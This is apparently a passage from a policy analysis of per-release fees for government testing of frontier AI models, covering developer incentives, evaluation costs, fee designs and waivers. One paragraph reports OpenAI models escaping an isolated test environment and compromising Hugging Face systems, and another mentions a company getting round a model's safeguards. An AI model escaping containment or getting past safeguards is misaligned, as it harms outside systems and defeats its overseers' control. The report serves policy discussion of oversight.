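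Lawmakers have mixed the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act uses computation to identify frontier developers and then adds duties according to their revenue and spending. Its $1 billion spending threshold for large developers matches the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, but covers three years of spending instead of one. Under the bill, outside verifiers mainly review the company's safety framework, governance and monitoring. Anthropic's 2026 policy, with its regular reports and extra analyses for big advances, closely resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

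Their approach suits disclosure better than testing. A company can write one report about everything it is doing, but an evaluator has to test particular weights with particular tools, and an approval has to apply to something specific. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a possible way around this in their discussion of model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They would let each company divide its models however it liked, as long as an up-to-date spec covered every version on offer. A law could treat safety assessments the same way. The developer could group ten versions under one assessment or give each its own, and the regulator would only have to check whether the assessment still held for the version in use.

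## How would developers respond to a per-release fee, and how could it be designed?

A developer that finishes a new version of a model would have four main options under a per-release fee. It could submit the version straight away, merge it with a later update, call it a change too minor to submit, or keep it for internal use. A fee makes submitting straight away less attractive, but for a large company the fee would usually be a small part of the cost of submitting, and waiting for the evaluation would cost much more.

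### The developer's choice

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The fee for a new drug application, $4.6 million, is about 0.03% of that. If a release added 1% to the company's revenue, or about $13 million a week, the extra revenue would cover the fee in two and a half days. Even if the costs of running the model took half of the extra revenue, the developer would earn back the fee in five days.

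Submitting a model has costs besides the fee. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the testing a company must do beforehand, not the agency's decision. An AI developer would likewise have to run its own tests, write up the results and give evaluators secure access.

A developer gains by merging an update into the next one when the fee saved exceeds the revenue lost by waiting. If the fee is *F*, the update would bring in *g* a week, and the next update will be ready in *m* weeks, this means *F* > *gm*. With a drug-sized fee, a developer would gain by merging a release that earns $13 million a week only if the next one is due within two and a half days. If the next update is four weeks away, the developer would gain by merging any update that earns less than $1.15 million a week, which is a little under 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue. Many changes to a model's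 tone or formatting probably earn less than that. Such a fee would therefore mostly hold back small updates, much as the fee on major changes to generic drugs seems to have done.

A developer that labels a significant update as minor avoids both the fee and the wait for an evaluation. If the evaluation takes four weeks and the developer can't release the model in the meantime, the wait costs $52 million, more than eleven times the fee. Abolishing the fee would therefore remove only about 8% of the incentive to mislabel. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be about $18 million to offset the saved fee, and nearly $230 million to offset the saved time as well.

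Some proposed fines are small compared with what a release earns. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill under which a developer that refused the National Security Agency access for testing could owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A release worth $13 million a week earns nearly $1.9 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 5% of that. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, allows up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its reporting rules, which might also be less than the release earns. But the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, and a company couldn't treat a court order as a cost of doing business.

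If the evaluator can't delay a release, the developer loses little by waiting for a report, so the fee makes up a larger share of what it saves by not submitting. In a voluntary system, the developer can decline to submit. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, warns that AI companies can leave the present arrangement at any time. A fee would therefore discourage submissions most where the evaluator has little power to require them.

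A company that keeps a model internal gives up the revenue from releasing it, so the fee alone would rarely persuade it to withhold a valuable model. But the company could still use a withheld model for research, or train a cheaper model on its outputs and sell only that one, paying one fee instead of two. The evaluator might then never see the stronger model.

### Developers with little revenue

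A company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer could have revenue as low as about $17 million a year, and a single $4.6 million fee would take more than a quarter of that. It would also have to be spending at least $333 million a year on AI development, though, and the fee is only 1.4% of that amount. Investors funding the development could probably cover one fee, but twelve a year would come to about $55 million, or 17% of the development budget.

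The Institute for Security and Technology describes audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. It argues that the effect on competition depends on which companies the law covers and who pays for compliance. Unlike an established developer, a newcomer has to pay before it has many customers to spread the cost over.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, may earn even less from each release, because other companies can run the model and sell access to it without paying the developer. If a release brings in $50,000 a week from support contracts, a $4.6 million fee would take 92 weeks to earn back. Such a developer would have a strong reason to avoid submitting its models. Yet these models arguably need testing more than most, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

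A foreign developer might publish a model's weights without submitting the model to any US evaluator. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, wants CAISI to test open and foreign models as well as American commercial ones. Submission fees could pay for testing an unsubmitted model only if other developers' fees were high enough to cover it.

### What it costs to evaluate one model

Published figures cover only part of the cost of an evaluation, and the most precise ones are for running standard tests. The Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests of how well they act as agents, or about $4,400 per model. A single run of a test in which an AI tries to reproduce research papers costs about $9,500.

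One run isn't enough for a reliable result. In one test, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt succeeded eight times in a row only 25% of the time. Running all nine tests eight times would raise the cost to about $36,000 per model.

The evaluator also has to choose a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. In one comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between setups. Spending more didn't always give a better result. On a test of using websites, one setup cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another, with a different model, cost $171 and completed 42%. An evaluator would need to try several setups to find the most a model can do.

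These tests mostly measure useful skills such as coding and research. Testing whether a model can help with weapons also requires specialists, secure computers and sometimes classified information. Staff account for much of the cost. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It budgets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs.

IFP calculated in May 2026 that CAISI had about $15 million a year and needed $84 million to do everything the government had asked of it. The $84 million includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field. Adding a proportional share of support costs raises the $13.7 million to about $22 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 55 text models in the year to December 5, 2026, so this works out to $400,000 per model. If CAISI tested only the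 16 that began a new generation or updated a top model, the cost would be $1.4 million each.

Testing one more model seems to cost roughly $1 million, though this is a rough estimate because the $22 million also covers foreign models and research on international competition. Recovering the entire $84 million from those 16 releases would take a fee of $5.3 million per release. Most of the difference is the fixed cost of maintaining an evaluator.

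*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a lower estimate, suggesting that thorough and timely tests of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. It also points out that a capability quickly becomes cheaper to use after it first appears. Testing for a known danger should therefore get cheaper, even if testing the newest models doesn't.

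The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. If developers had to repay the setup cost through fees on 17 submissions in the first year, each fee would rise by $9 million to $16 million.

Nuclear licensing fees have a similar problem. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Unlocking Nuclear Innovation through NRC Fee Reform* (2023) objects that the first companies to seek licenses for advanced reactors pay for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write procedures and train staff, which also benefits later applicants. The group argues that fees should reflect who benefits from licensing, and that the public benefits too. The same argument supports using public money to build an AI evaluator, even if developers pay to run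 it.

### Four ways to raise $100 million

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator needs $100 million a year, the minimum Sexton wants for CAISI, from three developers. Developer A releases two new model families and ten point releases a year, B releases one family and three point releases, and C releases one family and no point releases.

The evaluator could charge the same for each of the 17 releases, charge only for the four new families, or charge half as much for a point release as for a family. It could also copy the split the drug program has used since 2017, raising 20% of the money from fees on new families and 80% from equal annual fees. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

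| Design | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total if A merges ten point releases into two | Saved by relabeling a family as a point release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fee per release | 70.6 | 23.5 | 5.9 | 52.9 | 0 |
| Fee per family | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Half fee for point releases | 66.7 | 23.8 | 9.5 | 61.9 | 4.8 |
| 20% from families, 80% annual | 36.7 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 100 | 5 |

The equal fee is $5.9 million per release. If A merges its ten point releases into two, it saves $47.1 million and the evaluator's income falls to about $53 million. The evaluator would have less work, but its costs would probably not fall much. If $83 million of its costs are fixed and each submission costs $1 million to test, handling eight fewer submissions saves it only $8 million.

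The other developers could have to pay the difference. The next year, the evaluator would have to raise $92 million from nine releases, so the fee would rise to $10.2 million. B's bill would go from $23.5 million to $40.9 million, and C's from $5.9 million to $10.2 million, although neither had changed its behavior. B would then have more reason to merge its own updates, which would raise the fee again.

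Charging only for new families avoids the shortfall, but $25 million then depends on whether a model counts as a new family. A company that trained a small, cheap model from scratch would owe as much as one that trained its next flagship, so it might trim down an existing model instead to stay within the same family. The half fee gives developers less reason to relabel their models but still leaves the evaluator $38 million short when A merges its updates.

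The split with annual fees is the most stable of the four. A can merge its updates without changing anyone's bill. But C pays $31.7 million for a single release, more than five times its bill under the equal fee. A start-up in C's position might well decide not to become a frontier developer.

Another design would charge developers $1 million per submission, which is what a test costs, and raise the other $83 million through annual fees proportional to each developer's AI development spending. Suppose A accounts for 60% of that spending, B for 35% and C for 5%. A would pay $61.8 million, B $33.1 million and C about $5.2 million. If A merged its point releases, it and the evaluator would each save $8 million, and B's and C's fees would not rise.

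The weak point of a fee based on spending is measuring the spending. The FRONTIER Act defines spending regardless of how a company treats its costs for accounting or tax purposes, which would limit some manipulation. But the definition includes security and evaluation, so under a fee based on it, a company would owe more if it did more safety testing. A fee law should leave those items out, though companies might then describe ordinary development as security work.

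Under this design A also supplies 62% of the evaluator's income, compared with 37% under equal annual fees. Charging by size lowers fees for small developers but makes the evaluator depend more on the largest one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would limit the share of a private evaluator's revenue that can come from any single developer. With only three developers paying, no limit below a third could work. More paying developers or public funding would make the evaluator less dependent on any one developer.

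### The case for a pure per-release fee

Although the equal fee does badly when A merges its updates, it has advantages. A pays for the 12 evaluations it causes, out of 17 in total. C, which causes one, pays less than under any of the other three designs in the table. A developer saves nothing by relabeling a new family as a point release, so the evaluator never has to argue about which is which to bill for it. If A ships more models than expected, the evaluator receives more money in the same year.

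Merging updates into fewer releases can also be good for safety. A developer that ships four versions a year instead of twelve gives evaluators more time to test each one. Companies would be unlikely to withhold important releases, since the fee equals a few days of revenue, and most of the updates they merged would be minor.

These arguments are most convincing if submission is compulsory and Congress pays the evaluator's fixed costs. The fee could then be about $1 million, and A's merging would cause no shortfall. If the next update were four weeks away, a developer would gain by merging the current update into it only if having the current one out was worth less than $250,000 a week.

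A fee that has to cover the whole budget is much harder to defend. Developers pay nearly six times what it costs to test one more model, which discourages many updates that would be worth testing. The evaluator also has a financial reason to count every small change as a release, and developers would suspect this motive even when the evaluator was right to count one.

A per-release fee could discourage developers from releasing safety fixes. In June 2026, according to Sexton, the US government effectively suspended access to Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. An update that closes such a gap may bring in no revenue, so any fee would be a reason to delay it. The law could exempt updates that only strengthen safeguards or restore a version the evaluator has already tested. It would also need to define a safety fix, because developers would otherwise add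 new features to exempt updates.

### Caps, retries, refunds and waivers

Congress could combine any of these designs with other rules. Apart from the ARI proposals, the AI rules discussed here are hypothetical, and most adapt a feature of drug fees.

A yearly cap would limit how many times a developer pays for one family. Suppose each family owes at most three fees a year, and A's point releases are split evenly between its two families. The evaluator would then collect ten fees instead of 17, so each would have to be $10 million. A would pay $60 million, B $30 million and C $10 million. Once a family had reached the cap, its developer would have no financial reason to hold back another update to it. But C would pay $4 million more than without the cap, and A could still merge updates and cut the evaluator's income by $20 million.

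Capping the fee doesn't make testing cheaper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed capping its fees for some licensing reviews, partly to make itself more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports changing the commission's fees, doubts that the caps would do that. If an AI evaluator's work cost more than its capped fees covered, it would have to test less thoroughly or find the money elsewhere.

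If resubmission were free, as it is for drug companies, developers would have one less reason to argue with the evaluator instead of fixing the problem. Unlimited retries would be risky, though, because test results vary. If a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Developers could also train a model to pass the particular tests it had failed. The evaluator could allow one free retry, ask what had changed, and consider the earlier results along with the new ones.

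Refunds are useful if a developer cancels before testing starts, since the evaluator has done little work. Refunding the fee when a developer withdraws a model because of the evaluator's findings would reward responsible behavior, but the evaluator would lose money whenever it found something serious enough to stop a release. Refunding the fee when the evaluator misses a deadline would encourage it to rush. Basing refunds only on how much work the evaluator had done would avoid both problems.

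Waivers could protect start-ups, universities and nonprofit developers of open models. But under the equal annual fees, excusing C would add almost $16 million to the bills of both A and B. The evaluator's staff may also be reluctant to grant waivers. Lietzan notes in The Regulatory Review that the resources needed to run waiver programs may discourage agencies funded entirely by fees from running them, even when they would benefit the public. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the waivers itself. A waiver should excuse a developer from the fee but not from testing, since a small company's model could be dangerous too.

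ARI's blueprint would apply to few start-ups, because it covers only companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Limiting coverage this way is simpler than offering a waiver, but it exempts smaller developers from the testing rules as well as the fees.

### Updates that developers don't submit

An evaluator could approve some updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices that use AI. If an update passed the agreed tests, the developer could release it without paying or waiting.

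This would work best with cheap tests, which exist for only some abilities. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for some question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, the best reduction was only 3.5-fold. Hacking is such a task, so a quick test for it might still cost more than a quarter as much as the full version. As with devices, the evaluator would also have to trust the developer's own results.

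Spot checks would provide some protection. The evaluator could use a public model as an ordinary customer does and look for unreported changes. OpenAI made at least nine updates without a new name in the year to December 2026. If an evaluator had picked two at random, each update would have had a 22% chance of being checked. That is close to the one-in-five chance in the earlier calculation, so the penalty for mislabeling an update would still have to be very large.

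ARI also proposes examinations "for cause," which a safety incident or a whistleblower could prompt. These target the evaluator's effort better than random checks, but they depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Both kinds of check usually happen after people have started using the model. They would also need their own funding, because the developer hasn't paid a fee if it hasn't submitted anything.

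### Charging for internal use

A fee on public releases wouldn't apply to models that a developer uses only internally, even though these models can still harm outsiders. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face. An evaluation at public release would have come too late, though it is unclear whether earlier outside testing would have prevented the attack.

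ARI would define deployment to include internal use. If a per-release fee used the same definition, developers might owe it for every checkpoint that employees tried. At $5.9 million each, 30 checkpoints would cost $176 million. A developer could reduce the bill by letting employees try fewer checkpoints, which might be safer, or by describing the work as development rather than use. Testing every checkpoint would also be expensive for the evaluator. Hugging Face cites research finding that, for a family of small models, evaluating every saved checkpoint could cost more than pretraining.

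Internal models are also hard for an evaluator to count. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company can't easily hide a new product, partly because insurers pay only for recognized products and licensed providers. No outsider has to pay for or approve an AI model that a company runs on its own computers. An evaluator could inspect computing records, but it would need the right to see them and enough staff to understand them.

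An annual fee based on development spending would cover internal work without anyone having to count checkpoints. It would suit the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews of the largest developers, which cover internal use as well as releases. But a company would pay the same whether or not it ran a dangerous model internally, so the fee wouldn't deter it from doing so. Deterrence would have to come from rules about when the company must test a model or stop using it.

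### Should the same event trigger testing and payment?

Under a per-release fee, submitting a model triggers both the evaluation and the charge. Congress could separate the two. For example, it could require developers to submit any version with new abilities, weaker safeguards or wide internal use, but base the fee on the developer's size and the number of model families it has released.

The trigger for testing should cover changes that nobody anticipated, and evaluators should be able to revise it as they learn what makes models dangerous. The trigger for payment should instead use facts that an accountant can check, and it should change rarely so that developers can plan and the evaluator can predict its income. If the same definition is used for both, every decision to test more models also raises some developers' fees, and companies that object to the cost will fight the testing rule.

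The main argument for keeping them together is that the evaluator's revenue should rise with its workload. If A made 20 point releases instead of ten, the evaluator would need another $10 million at $1 million per test, but the split between family and annual fees would bring in nothing extra that year. A small charge per submission would solve this. So would a reserve that covered the shortfall, if annual fees rose the following year to reflect the larger workload. The charge would track the workload more precisely, but the reserve would give developers less reason to withhold an update.

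On balance, evaluations and fees should mostly have different triggers, with at most a small fee on each submission. The exception is a voluntary service in which a developer requests a particular test, because it then makes sense for the request to trigger both the test and the fee.

Separating them also affects what happens when a developer doesn't pay. The FDA can enforce its fees by refusing new applications from companies that owe them, because a refused drug stays off the market. An AI evaluator that can't block releases shouldn't refuse to test a model over an unpaid bill, because the developer could release it anyway and avoid both the fee and the test. The evaluator would do better to test the model on time and collect the fee later, with interest and a penalty.
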